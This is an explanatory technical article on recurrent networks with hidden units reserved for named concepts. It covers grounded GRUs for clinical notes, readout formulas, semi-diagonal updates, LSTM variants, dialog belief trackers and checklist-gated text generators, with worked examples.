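# Recurrent networks with hidden units tied to named concepts

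## What a recurrent network remembers and what it means to read it

A recurrent neural network is a machine learning model for sequences, such as the words of a document or the readings of a bedside monitor. It processes one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. This vector is its only record of earlier items. Training sets the weights that govern how the numbers change but does not label the numbers. The hidden state of a trained network is usually a few hundred decimals with no obvious connection to the subject of the input. That is a drawback in fields such as medicine, where people want to know what a model has inferred and when. Researchers have therefore built recurrent networks in which chosen numbers in the hidden state each track one thing that a person can name.

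For example, *Grounded Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vani, Jernite and Sontag, 2017) describes a network that reads the discharge summary from a patient's intensive care stay word by word. One number in its hidden state stands for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that clinicians shorten to "afib". When the network reaches the phrase "patient went into afib", that number rises. A person watching it can see that the model's prediction has shifted towards the diagnosis and which words caused the shift.

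A *concept* is a property with a human definition that can be true, false or measured at a given step, such as atrial fibrillation. The model's *belief* is its current estimate that the concept holds, given the input so far; the term doesn't imply consciousness. A *grounded unit* is one number in the hidden state that the designer reserves for one named concept. The remaining numbers are *control units*, which can store whatever else the model must remember. A grounded unit's *trace* is the sequence of values it takes as the model reads the text. In the example, the trace might stay nearly flat through "patient went into" and then jump at "afib".

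### How the hidden state changes

Every recurrent network follows the same general rule:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (for text, a vector that represents one word), $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state before that word and $h_t$ is the hidden state after it. The function $f$ uses the same weights at every step, and the hidden state usually starts as all zeros. If a remark in the first line of a note matters on the last page, the hidden state has to carry it through every step in between. The notes in one of the collections that Vani and colleagues used average about 1,700 words.

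The simplest networks are poor at this, because they overwrite each unit completely at every step. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a remedy that later became known as the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. It consists of four equations, given here in the notation of Vani and colleagues:

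$$z_t = \sigma(Z[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_z)$$

$$r_t = \sigma(R[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_r)$$

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W[r_t \odot h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_w)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

The square brackets join two vectors end to end. Training determines the weight matrices $Z$, $R$ and $W$ and the vectors of constants $b_z$, $b_r$ and $b_w$. The logistic sigmoid, $\sigma$, squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ does the same for the range from −1 to 1. The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication.

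The update gate $z_t$ has one value per unit, which sets how far that unit moves at this step. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the calculation of the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$, the proposed new content. The last equation blends the old state with the candidate. Suppose a unit is at 0.1 before the word "afib", its candidate value is 0.9 and its update gate is 0.8. The new value is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.74. If the next word is uninformative and the gate falls to 0.05, even a candidate of −0.3 only brings the unit down to about 0.69. A GRU retains a fact by keeping the update gate low in this way. Because each new value lies between the old value and the candidate, a unit that starts at zero always stays between −1 and 1.

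Each row of $Z$, $R$ and $W$ contains a weight for every number in the previous state, so any unit can influence any other. The direction of the update gate varies between papers. Cho and colleagues wrote the last equation with $z_t$ and $1 - z_t$ exchanged, whereas Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) used the form above in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*.

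A long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design than the GRU, has a second vector called the memory cell alongside its hidden state. Three gates control what the cell forgets, what enters it and how much of it shows in the hidden state. The GRU has no separate cell and, as Chung and colleagues point out, exposes its whole state at every step.

### Why an ordinary hidden unit has no name

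An ordinary network produces a diagnosis by taking a weighted sum of the final hidden state and converting it into a probability. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. The final hidden state affects the loss only through these weighted sums. A sum of 2 can come from one unit with value 0.5 and weight 4, or from fifty units that each have value 0.1 and weight 0.4. Both give the same prediction and the same loss, so the training objective does not favour using a single unit.

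Even the position of a unit in the vector is arbitrary. An appendix to *Federated Learning of Models Pre-Trained on Different Features with Consensus Graphs* (2023) shows that the units of a GRU can be reordered by applying the same reordering to the rows of the input weights, the rows and columns of the hidden-state weights, and the biases. Reordering the output weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists the corresponding steps for the LSTM. A network with 128 hidden units therefore has 128! equivalent orderings, a number with 216 digits. The sign of a GRU unit is also arbitrary. Because $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, flipping the signs of the right weights flips the sign of the unit without changing the predictions. So if high values of unit 77 go with atrial fibrillation in one network, there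 is an equally good network in which low values of unit 12 do.

Reordering hidden units only changes which unit carries which meaning, and each meaning could still be intact. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove that a network can also keep exactly the same function while it gains extra units whose effects cancel, splits one unit's work among several copies, or rescales its units. In their small demonstrations, networks with identical outputs had nearly uncorrelated internal similarity patterns. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer and no recurrence, so they apply to a GRU only by analogy. They also show that an added constraint, such as a preference for the smallest weights that implement the function, can remove this ambiguity under some conditions.

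Experiments on trained recurrent networks mostly agree with this picture. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that each word generally changes almost every hidden unit, and that a single unit may respond strongly to a set of words. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other designs to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. The units of an LSTM were hard to interpret when plotted one by one, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the whole hidden vector. The state moved roughly along a line, towards one end at words like "amazing" and towards the other at words like "horrible", while neutral words barely moved it. The network's estimate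 of sentiment could therefore be read from a weighted combination of many units, but not from any single unit.

There are well-known exceptions. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. One memory cell tracked the length of the line, and another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for passages of about 230 characters. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network only to predict the next byte of Amazon reviews. A threshold on one of its 4,096 units classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all of them. One possible reason is in the GRU equations, where the gates act on each unit separately. Arbitrarily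 mixing the units would therefore change the function, which may make single units somewhat better places to store a quantity. But the training did not specify a sentiment unit, and the researchers had to search for it. A hospital that wants to follow several thousand diagnoses cannot count on finding such a unit for each.

There is a similar debate about transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, although making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A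 reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), shows that larger models need more neurons for each token; the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. These neurons are in feed-forward layers, which do not carry a state from step to step, so the findings apply only loosely to a GRU. They do suggest that the old view of single units was too pessimistic about how badly they mix concepts. However, a neuron that is easy to describe after training may not represent the concept the user had in mind.

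### Three questions behind the word "readable"

People call a hidden state readable in at least three senses, and a good result in one sense may say little about the others.

To test whether a concept can be predicted from a network's hidden state, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression, after the network itself has been trained. If the probe does well on new texts, the hidden state contains information about the concept. Ordinary networks often pass this test, as the sentiment networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues would. Applying a GRU's own output weights after every word gives a running estimate for each diagnosis, even in a network without grounded units.

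*Does the named unit carry that concept and nothing else?* This is a much stricter requirement. Suppose the atrial fibrillation unit settles at 0.80 for affected patients who had surgery and at 0.70 for affected patients who did not. A doctor would read the gap as a difference in confidence, but the rest of the network could use it to infer which patients had surgery. Information that a unit carries beyond the value of its concept is called *leakage*. Vani and colleagues recognized this risk in their own design, warning that a model can use unconstrained grounded units to store other information, especially when the concept is rare. For the sentiment unit, the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% indicates that the other units add little about sentiment, but it doesn't show what else the sentiment unit may hold.

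A network can contain information that it does not use to produce its output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can encode linguistic properties that the main task does not need, so a successful probe does not prove that the network uses the information. A more direct test is an *intervention*, in which a researcher sets the unit to a chosen value and observes what the model then does. When Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated text, it produced positive or negative reviews to match, though some of the negative ones also contained favourable sentences. This is good evidence that the network uses the unit. A grounded unit with a perfect trace could still fail this test if the decision reaches the output through the control units instead. Such a path around the named concepts is called a *side channel*.

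How much of this a user needs depends on the purpose. Accurate prediction may be enough for a clinician who wants a running summary of what a note supports. If the clinician also wants to correct the model by overwriting a belief, the unit that stores it must influence the decision, and it should not carry other information that the correction would destroy.

Researchers have three main ways to make a recurrent network's state readable. They can reserve grounded units before training and restrict what may change them. They can leave an ordinary network as it is and use probes to read out the concepts after training. Or they can use a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts named concepts and must then base its decision on those predictions.

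## Reserving a hidden unit for each concept

The most direct way to make the hidden state readable is to reserve a unit for each concept before training. Vani and colleagues call their version a Grounded Recurrent Neural Network. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018), which proposes a different model for the same hospital task, describes it as a modified GRU with dimensions dedicated to individual labels. The network differs from an ordinary GRU in how it divides the hidden state, how it turns that state into predictions, and which weights it allows between units.

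The idea came partly from recurrent entity networks, which give each entity in a story its own recurrent network. This was impractical for the thousands of medical codes that Vani and colleagues had to track, so they gave each code a single hidden unit.

### Splitting the state

The designer begins with a list of concepts. For one dataset of hospital notes, Vani and colleagues took the 4,000 most frequent diagnosis codes and 1,000 procedure codes. They then split the hidden state into two parts:

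$$h_t = [g_t, c_t]$$

The vector $g_t$ contains one grounded unit for each concept, in the order of the list, and $c_t$ contains the control units. With 5,000 codes and 128 control units, the hidden state has 5,128 numbers, of which 5,000 have names.

Both parts follow the GRU equations, so every grounded unit starts at 0 and stays between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means the text so far gives strong evidence for the concept, and a value near −1 means it gives strong evidence against the concept.

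The network needs control units because one number per concept cannot store all the context a sentence requires. For example, when the network reaches "fibrillation" in the phrase "no evidence of atrial fibrillation", its input vector represents that word alone. The atrial fibrillation unit can store how well the earlier text supports the diagnosis, but it cannot also store the fact that "no" came four words earlier. Control units can store that fact, or the fact that the current paragraph is about the patient's mother. When Vani and colleagues removed the control units, the models always performed worse.

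The control units are as hard to interpret as the units of any other GRU. A doctor who follows the trace can see that the belief in atrial fibrillation did not rise at the word "fibrillation", but not which control units kept it from rising.

### From a unit's value to a probability

The grounded network does without the ordinary GRU's weighted sum over all hidden units. Its prediction $\tilde{y}$ for a concept depends on that concept's own unit, $g$, and on one learned constant, $b$:

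$$\tilde{y} = \sigma\left(\sigma^{-1}\left(\frac{g+1}{2}\right) + b\right)$$

The fraction rescales $g$ from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1. The function $\sigma^{-1}$, the logit, converts a probability $p$ into its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The formula then adds $b$ and converts the result back into a probability.

A little algebra gives a simpler form. Substituting $(g+1)/2$ for $p$ cancels the twos:

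$$\sigma^{-1}\left(\frac{g+1}{2}\right) = \ln\frac{1+g}{1-g} = 2\,\text{artanh}(g)$$

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. The prediction is therefore

$$\tilde{y} = \sigma(2\,\text{artanh}(g) + b)$$

or, written as odds,

$$\frac{\tilde{y}}{1-\tilde{y}} = e^{b} \times \frac{1+g}{1-g}$$

When $g$ is 0, the last fraction equals 1 and the probability is $\sigma(b)$. A unit at zero therefore represents the base rate set by $b$, which is 50% only if $b$ is 0. Vani and colleagues added the constant so that the units could centre on 0 whether a label was common or rare. Without it, the unit for a diagnosis that affects 1% of patients would have to be at −0.98 to express that base rate.

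It follows that $g$ is not a probability, and neither is $(g+1)/2$ unless $b$ is 0. The same value can correspond to very different predictions:

| Value of the grounded unit | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 43% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 69% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 96% | 50% |

Most medical codes are closer to the right-hand column. The notes in the 5,000-code dataset have about 16 codes each, so the average code applies to roughly 0.3% of them. If $b$ matches that frequency, the unit's value has to exceed 0.994 before the predicted probability passes 50%. In a plot of the raw values, everything from "unlikely" to "almost certain" would fall in a thin strip at the top. Anyone showing the trace to a clinician should first convert each value with the formula, and should not compare the raw values of different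 units.

The odds form has the same structure as Bayes' rule, with prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, but $\sigma(b)$ need not match the concept's actual frequency, because training adjusts $b$ together with all the other weights. A network could learn a value of $b$ that is too high and still make equally good final predictions if the unit drifts downwards through neutral text. Comparing $\sigma(b)$ with the actual frequency is a simple way to check for this.

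This readout removes the ambiguities of order and sign that make ordinary hidden units anonymous. The error for atrial fibrillation enters the network only through the atrial fibrillation unit, and a higher value always means a higher probability. The readout also closes one possible side channel, because the control units can affect a prediction only by changing the value of the concept's unit. However, the formula applies to the state after the last word, so by itself it does not stop a unit from taking on another meaning partway through a note and returning to the right value by the end. For this reason, Vani and colleagues also trained on shortened notes.

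### Limiting what can change a unit

In a GRU with full weight matrices, all 5,000 grounded units could still influence one another directly. Vani and colleagues objected to this because such a large model overfits when training data is limited, and because free units are prone to leakage.

The loss function may explain why rare concepts are the most exposed. For a concept that is absent from a note, the standard loss is $-\ln(1-\tilde{y})$. If the base rate is 50% and the unit ends at 0.5 instead of 0, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.39. If the base rate is 0.3%, the same drift raises the loss from about 0.003 to about 0.010, an increase roughly a hundred times smaller. In almost every note, the unit can therefore move over much of its range without increasing the loss much, which makes it a convenient place to keep information that helps with some other diagnosis.

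Their remedy is the *semi-diagonal update*, in which a grounded unit may read itself, the control units and the input, but no other grounded unit. The matrices $Z$, $R$ and $W$ all have the same layout. Each row belongs to one unit that the network is about to update, and each column belongs to one number that the unit may read:

| | Old grounded units | Old control units | Current word |
|---|---|---|---|
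| **Rows for grounded units** | Diagonal only | Full | Full |
| **Rows for control units** | Full | Full | Full |

The upper-left block has one row and one column per concept. Its off-diagonal entries are fixed at zero, so the row for atrial fibrillation has a weight for that unit's previous value and zeros for hypertension, heart failure and every other concept. The next two blocks are full, so the unit also receives input from all the control units and the whole vector for the current word. The control units have no restrictions and receive input from every grounded unit. Because the only block that would grow with the square of the number of concepts is diagonal, the model's size grows linearly with that number.

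For a single grounded unit, the update gate and the candidate become

$$z_t = \sigma(\alpha\, g_{t-1} + u \cdot c_{t-1} + v \cdot x_t + \beta)$$

$$\tilde{g}_t = \tanh(\alpha' r_t\, g_{t-1} + u' \cdot (\rho_t \odot c_{t-1}) + v' \cdot x_t + \beta')$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are the unit's two diagonal weights, the vectors $u$, $v$, $u'$ and $v'$ are the rest of its rows, and $\beta$ and $\beta'$ are constants. The unit's reset gate is $r_t$, and $\rho_t$ contains the reset gates of the control units.

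One grounded unit can still affect another through the control units. If the heart failure unit rises at one word, it can change a control unit at the next word, which can change the atrial fibrillation unit at the word after that. Vani and colleagues intended this and designed the control state to capture correlations between labels. Heart failure and atrial fibrillation often occur together, so this route can improve predictions. The drawback for a reader is that the atrial fibrillation trace may rise at a word unrelated to heart rhythm because heart failure was mentioned two words earlier.

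One grounded unit can also affect another by a faster route. The control units' reset gates, $\rho_t$, depend on all the old grounded values and enter the candidate for every grounded unit, so a change in the heart failure unit can alter the atrial fibrillation unit at the next word. Vani and colleagues describe the update as depending only on the unit's previous value, the input and the control state, which is slightly stricter than their equations.

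The order of one multiplication determines whether this faster route exists. In PyTorch's *GRU*, the version in a widely used programming library, the reset gate acts after the multiplication by the weight matrix:

$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + b_x + r_t \odot (W_h h_{t-1} + b_h))$$

Each unit's candidate then uses only that unit's own reset gate. With semi-diagonal matrices, a grounded unit's reset gate does not depend on the other grounded units, so the faster route disappears. PyTorch adopted this order for efficiency, but it also suits a designer who wants the restriction to hold exactly within each step. PyTorch's standard layer uses full matrices, so the designer would still have to write a custom cell or keep the forbidden weights at zero.

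The semi-diagonal update does not completely prevent the misuse of free units either. The unit for a rare disease could still hold unrelated information, since the control units can read it and pass the information on. The restriction makes this harder by removing all direct connections between that unit and the other grounded units. Experiments are needed to determine how much misuse remains in a trained network.

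### One step by hand

Suppose the atrial fibrillation unit is at −0.2 and the next word is "afib". The constant $b$ is −1, which gives a base rate of 27%. The contributions to the update gate and the candidate might be as follows, with numbers chosen for illustration:

| Contribution | Update gate | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The unit's old value | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Control units | 0.15 | 0.25 |
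| The word "afib" | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Constant | −0.30 | −0.08 |
| Sum | 0.85 | 1.47 |
| After σ or tanh | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The new value is a blend of 30% of the old value and 70% of the candidate:

$$g_t = 0.3 \times (-0.2) + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.57$$

To calculate the probability, $(1+0.57)/(1-0.57)$ is about 3.65, and its natural logarithm is about 1.30. Adding $b$ gives 0.30, and $\sigma(0.30)$ is about 0.57. The probability matches the unit's value only by coincidence. Before this word, the unit's value was −0.2 and the probability was 20%, so one word has nearly tripled the probability.

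Now suppose that the note goes on to say that the team ruled the diagnosis out. At the word "out", the control units hold the context "afib ruled", the candidate falls to −0.6 and the update gate is 0.5:

$$g_{t+1} = 0.5 \times 0.57 + 0.5 \times (-0.6) = -0.015$$

The probability drops to 26%, just under the base rate. A belief can also fall when the candidate is positive, as long as the candidate is below the current value. With the same gate and a candidate of 0.3, the unit would fall from 0.57 to 0.435 and the probability to 48%. This could happen when a later phrase makes the diagnosis less certain without contradicting it.

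PyTorch's update gate works the other way round, so a gate of 0.7 would keep 70% of −0.2 and add 30% of 0.9, which gives 0.13 instead of 0.57.

### Reading the text in both directions

Later words often clarify earlier ones, and recurrent networks that read a text in both directions are frequently more accurate. Vani and colleagues therefore built a bidirectional version. An ordinary GRU first reads the note from the last word to the first and produces a vector $s_t$ at each position. The grounded network then reads the note forward, taking $[x_t, s_t]$ as input instead of $x_t$.

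This changes the meaning of the trace. In a note that ends with "patient went into afib", the backward GRU has already processed "afib" by the time the grounded network reaches "patient". The atrial fibrillation unit may therefore rise at "patient", or at any other word before the evidence appears. Its value at step $t$ is no longer an estimate based only on the text so far, and the reader can no longer assume that the current word caused a jump. The vector $s_t$ also has unnamed entries, so the reader cannot easily tell how much of a rise came from later text.

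The last value is still a valid estimate for the complete note. The bidirectional version may be better for a hospital that only wants to assign codes to finished summaries, although its accuracy advantage was small and varied between datasets. It is poorly suited to showing when the evidence appeared.

The difference matters even more while a note is still being written. Each new word adds one point to the one-way network's trace and leaves the earlier points unchanged. In the bidirectional network, it also changes the backward vectors at earlier positions, which can change the whole trace.

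Madureira and Schlangen (2020), in *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders*, studied this kind of revision in other language models. They gave five models longer and longer beginnings of sentences from ten English datasets and recorded how often the outputs changed. On tasks that required a label for every word, only the plain one-way LSTM never changed a label it had already assigned. The bidirectional models revised their labels but kept most of their quality on partial sentences. The study used sentences, not hospital notes of well over a thousand words.

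The user can recover a belief based on the text so far by running the bidirectional network separately on the first word, the first two words, the first three and so on, and keeping only the last value from each run. This takes a lot of computation. In an ordinary bidirectional LSTM, the forward pass does not depend on the backward pass, so only the backward pass needs repeating, as Madureira and Schlangen point out. In the grounded design, the backward vectors are inputs to the forward pass, so both passes have to start again for each run. For an average note of 1,720 words, this means almost 1.5 million steps in each direction instead of 1,720.

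### The same split in an LSTM

Vani and colleagues tested grounding only in a GRU. They suggest that similar ideas would work in an LSTM or in the simpler Elman network, but they did not build either version. The LSTM is therefore an untested extension, though its equations show which choices a designer would face. With $m_t$ for the memory cell, they are

$$m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{m}_t$$

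$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate $\tilde{m}_t$ lies between −1 and 1. The designer would divide both the memory cell and the hidden state into grounded and control parts. The three gates and the candidate each have a weight matrix for the old hidden state, and all four matrices would need the semi-diagonal layout. An LSTM has no reset gate, so it would not have the faster route between grounded units, but the slower route through the control units would remain.

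The designer must also decide whether the hidden value or the cell value represents the belief. The hidden value stays between −1 and 1, as the readout requires, but a low output gate can make it small even when the cell value is large. If the cell is at 1.5 and the output gate is at 0.1, the hidden value is only 0.09, and the trace would look as if the network had found almost no evidence.

One solution is to fix the output gate at 1 for the grounded units. The belief is then $g = \tanh(m)$, and because artanh undoes tanh, the readout becomes $\sigma(2m + b)$. The cell now keeps a running total of evidence. With the forget gate at 1, each word can add or subtract up to 2 in log-odds. This is attractive in principle because independent pieces of evidence add in log-odds.

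Hospital notes are repetitive, however, and repeated mentions are not independent evidence. If a note mentions atrial fibrillation ten times and each mention adds 0.5 to the cell, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, even if all ten mentions come from a single observation. In a GRU, repeated mentions can only move the unit closer to its candidate value.

LSTMs learn to count in practice. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained small LSTMs and GRUs to recognize strings in which a run of "a"s is followed by an equally long run of "b"s. The training strings had up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM used a memory cell as a counter and handled strings with up to 256 of each, while the GRU made mistakes even within its training range. A grounded LSTM unit could likewise learn to count mentions, and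 the count would still correlate with the diagnosis and could be mistaken for a belief.

A designer can prevent this by tying the input gate to the forget gate, so that $i_t = 1 - f_t$. A cell that starts at 0 then stays between −1 and 1, so the original readout can use it directly, and the grounded unit follows the same blending rule as in a GRU. Weiss and colleagues note that tying the gates removes the LSTM's ability to count without limit in a single cell.

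## Other update rules that fix what a unit means

The semi-diagonal update, like tied gates in an LSTM, helps fix what a unit means by limiting what the unit can store. Other recurrent networks restrict the units' values directly, or assign a whole vector to one named thing. Researchers designed these networks for restaurant enquiries, river forecasts, stories and school exercises, and each suits a different kind of concept.

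### Exactly one value at a time

A telephone system that recommends restaurants must track what the caller wants. Its designers list the *slots* a caller can fill, such as food type, area and price range, and the possible values of each slot, such as Indian or Thai. Henderson, Thomson and Young (2014), in *Word-Based Dialog State Tracking with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave each slot its own recurrent network, which takes one step per turn of the conversation. The network carries forward a probability distribution over the slot's values, plus an extra value, None, for a caller who has not yet named any. It also carries forward an unnamed memory vector, which serves the same purpose as the control units in a grounded network.

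Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-domain Dialog State Tracking using Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a simpler version of the update. Each value $v$ first gets a score, and the scores then become probabilities:

$$g_v^t = w_1 \cdot \sigma\left(W_0[f_v^t, m^{t-1}, p_v^{t-1}, p_0^{t-1}] + b_0\right) + b_1$$

$$p_v^t = \frac{\exp(g_v^t)}{\exp(g_0^t) + \sum_{v'} \exp(g_{v'}^t)}$$

Here $f_v^t$ describes the latest turn, $m^{t-1}$ is the old memory vector and $p_0$ is the probability of None. (The published formula has $g_0$ in the numerator, which must be a misprint, because it would give every value the same probability.) The score for Thai depends on the input, the memory and the old probabilities of Thai and None, but not on that of Indian. This is close to the semi-diagonal update, except that the denominator forces the other probabilities to fall when one rises.

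A user can read these numbers directly, since 0.8 means 80%. The training labels, not the rule that the numbers sum to 1, determine which number stands for Thai, because they give the correct value after every turn. The input features also help. When the network scores Thai, it receives the phrase "Thai food" as a generic pattern, a value followed by "food". When it scores Indian, the same phrase produces no such pattern. In the version that uses only shared weights, two values with the same patterns and the same old probability always get the same score. Thai can therefore move ahead of Indian only if someone has mentioned one of them, and the network can track a cuisine that never occurred in its training data.

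Sharing weights also lets examples of one concept help train the network for others. Mrkšić and colleagues trained one set of weights on six domains, including restaurants, hotels and laptops. In five of the six, the shared network was more accurate than one trained on that domain alone, by 0.2 to 2 percentage points.

This approach fails when the system doesn't recognize a mention. In *Neural Belief Tracker*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) used typed restaurant conversations to test a tracker that matched exact words. It identified all of a user's requirements in 70.8% of turns. Adding a hand-made dictionary of 38 rephrasings, such as "affordable" for "cheap", raised this to 83.7%. Their own tracker compared word vectors instead and reached 84.4% without a dictionary.

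The update itself can be very small. Mrkšić and Vulić (2018), in *Fully Statistical Neural Belief Tracking*, separated the evidence in the latest turn, $y^t$, from the belief so far, $b^{t-1}$:

$$b^t = \text{softmax}\left(W_{\text{curr}}\, y^t + W_{\text{past}}\, b^{t-1}\right)$$

The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total. In the constrained version, each matrix has one number all along its diagonal and another number everywhere else, so training has only four numbers to learn. Suppose these are 5 and −1 for the latest turn, and 3 and 0 for the past. A caller who asked for Indian food now says "Thai, actually":

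| | Indian | Thai | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old belief | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Evidence in the latest turn | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Score from the latest turn | −0.90 | 4.50 | −0.90 |
| Score from the past | 2.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| New belief | 0.054 | 0.941 | 0.004 |

If the caller then says nothing about food, Thai falls from 94% to 88%, and after many such turns it settles at about 81%. With 5 in place of 3, it would instead rise to 98% at the first such turn. In both cases the trace changes without new evidence, which a GRU can avoid by closing its update gate.

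On the English test conversations, the constrained update reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 82.1% for unrestricted matrices and 84.2% for an older hand-written rule. The training set had only 600 conversations, which may be why the unrestricted matrices did no better. The hand-written rule blends the latest evidence with the old belief in fixed proportions, like a GRU whose update gate is fixed at one value. At the setting that worked best in the earlier study, 0.55, a single turn with no new evidence cuts a belief by more than half. The rule therefore needs an exception that keeps the previous choice when no value reaches 50%. When Mrkšić and Vulić learned the proportions in training and dropped the exception, accuracy fell to between 22% and 25%.

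Named beliefs also make it possible to average separately trained trackers. Henderson and colleagues averaged the probabilities of twelve trackers for a public challenge with 34 entries. Their best entry got every slot right in 76.8% of cases, and its distributions were closer to the correct ones than those of any other entry. Averaging works because a value such as Thai has the same position in every tracker, whereas averaging the hidden states of twelve ordinary GRUs would mix unrelated units.

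This design suits a concept with several values of which exactly one holds, such as smoking status in a hospital note, which could be "never", "former", "current" or "not mentioned". It would be a poor choice for a list of diagnoses, because a patient can have both atrial fibrillation and heart failure, and evidence for one would lower the value for the other. Henderson and colleagues faced the same problem with callers who ask for both an address and a phone number, so they used a separate sigmoid for each item a caller could request.

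### Facts that can only be crossed off

Once the system has chosen a restaurant, it has to describe it. It may need to say that the Red Door Cafe is good for breakfast, is in Cathedral Hill and does not allow children. Recurrent networks that write such sentences tend to leave facts out or repeat them. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, gave an LSTM an extra vector, $d$, that works as a checklist. It has a 1 for each fact that the sentence must include and a 0 for every other fact. After each word, the network updates it as follows:

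$$r_t = \sigma(W_{wr} w_t + \alpha W_{hr} h_{t-1})$$

$$d_t = r_t \odot d_{t-1}$$

The vector $w_t$ represents the current word, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the influence of the earlier words. An extra term added to the memory cell, $\tanh(W_{dc} d_t)$, lets the remaining facts influence the next word.

Because the reading gate $r_t$ is always between 0 and 1, an entry of $d$ can only fall. Suppose the gate for the fact about children is 0.95 at "not", 0.9 at "allow" and 0.1 at "children". The entry ends at

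$$1 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.0855$$

and the network has almost crossed the fact off.

An entry that starts at 0 stays at 0, so the units for irrelevant facts cannot store anything else. This prevents the problem that Vani and colleagues worried about with rare diagnoses. However, if the gate closes too early, no later word can restore the fact. Small losses also compound. A gate of 0.95 at each of 20 words leaves only 0.36 of the original value, so the gate has to stay very close to 1 until it should close.

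The multiplication rule does not guarantee that an entry falls when the sentence states the fact. The network could copy all the facts into its ordinary memory cells at the first word and then set the whole checklist to zero. To discourage this, Wen and colleagues added two penalties to the usual loss for predicting words:

$$F = L_{\text{words}} + \lVert d_T \rVert + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta\, \xi^{\lVert d_{t+1} - d_t \rVert}$$

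The first penalty is the length of the checklist vector after the last word, which is zero only if the network has crossed off every fact. The second grows steeply with the size of the change at each step. Wen and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.0001 and $\xi$ to 100. If the double bars mean ordinary Euclidean length, dropping one fact changes the vector by 1 and adds 0.01 to the penalty. Dropping four at once changes it by 2 and adds 1, whereas dropping them one at a time adds 0.04 in total.

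Neither penalty depends on the words. A network that crossed off one fact per word in a fixed order would keep both penalties low. The second penalty is even lower for gradual fading, since two drops of 0.5 add 0.002 in total, a fifth of what one full drop adds. The network has to learn the connection between a fact and its words from the training sentences. It can do so because it predicts the next word less well when its record of the remaining facts is wrong. In the examples that Wen and colleagues plotted, most gates closed at the right phrases, but errors occurred for facts with few training examples. Step labels that mark when each fact has been said would strengthen the connection. Snapshot learning, covered with the training methods in the next section, supplies such labels.

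Wen and colleagues measured the slot error rate, which is the number of missing and redundant facts divided by the number of required facts:

| Generator | Restaurants | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without gates on the checklist | 1.79% | 1.93% |
| LSTM with a hand-written rule for crossing off facts | 0.63% | 1.53% |
| Semantically conditioned LSTM | 0.62% | 0.78% |
| Semantically conditioned LSTM with two layers | 0.46% | 0.41% |

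The learned gate halved the error for hotels but barely improved on the hand-written rule for restaurants. All of these figures somewhat understate the generators' errors, because they cover only the best five of each generator's 20 candidate sentences, chosen by a ranking that penalized slot errors. The measure also relies on exact matches, so it cannot check yes-or-no facts such as whether a restaurant allows children. The hand-written rule fails on those facts, and Wen and colleagues introduced the learned gate to handle them, so the table leaves out the most relevant cases.

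This kind of checklist suits items that happen once and stay done, such as the findings a report has to include or the questions a nurse still has to ask. It cannot represent belief in a diagnosis, which may have to rise again after later evidence.

### Amounts that have to add up

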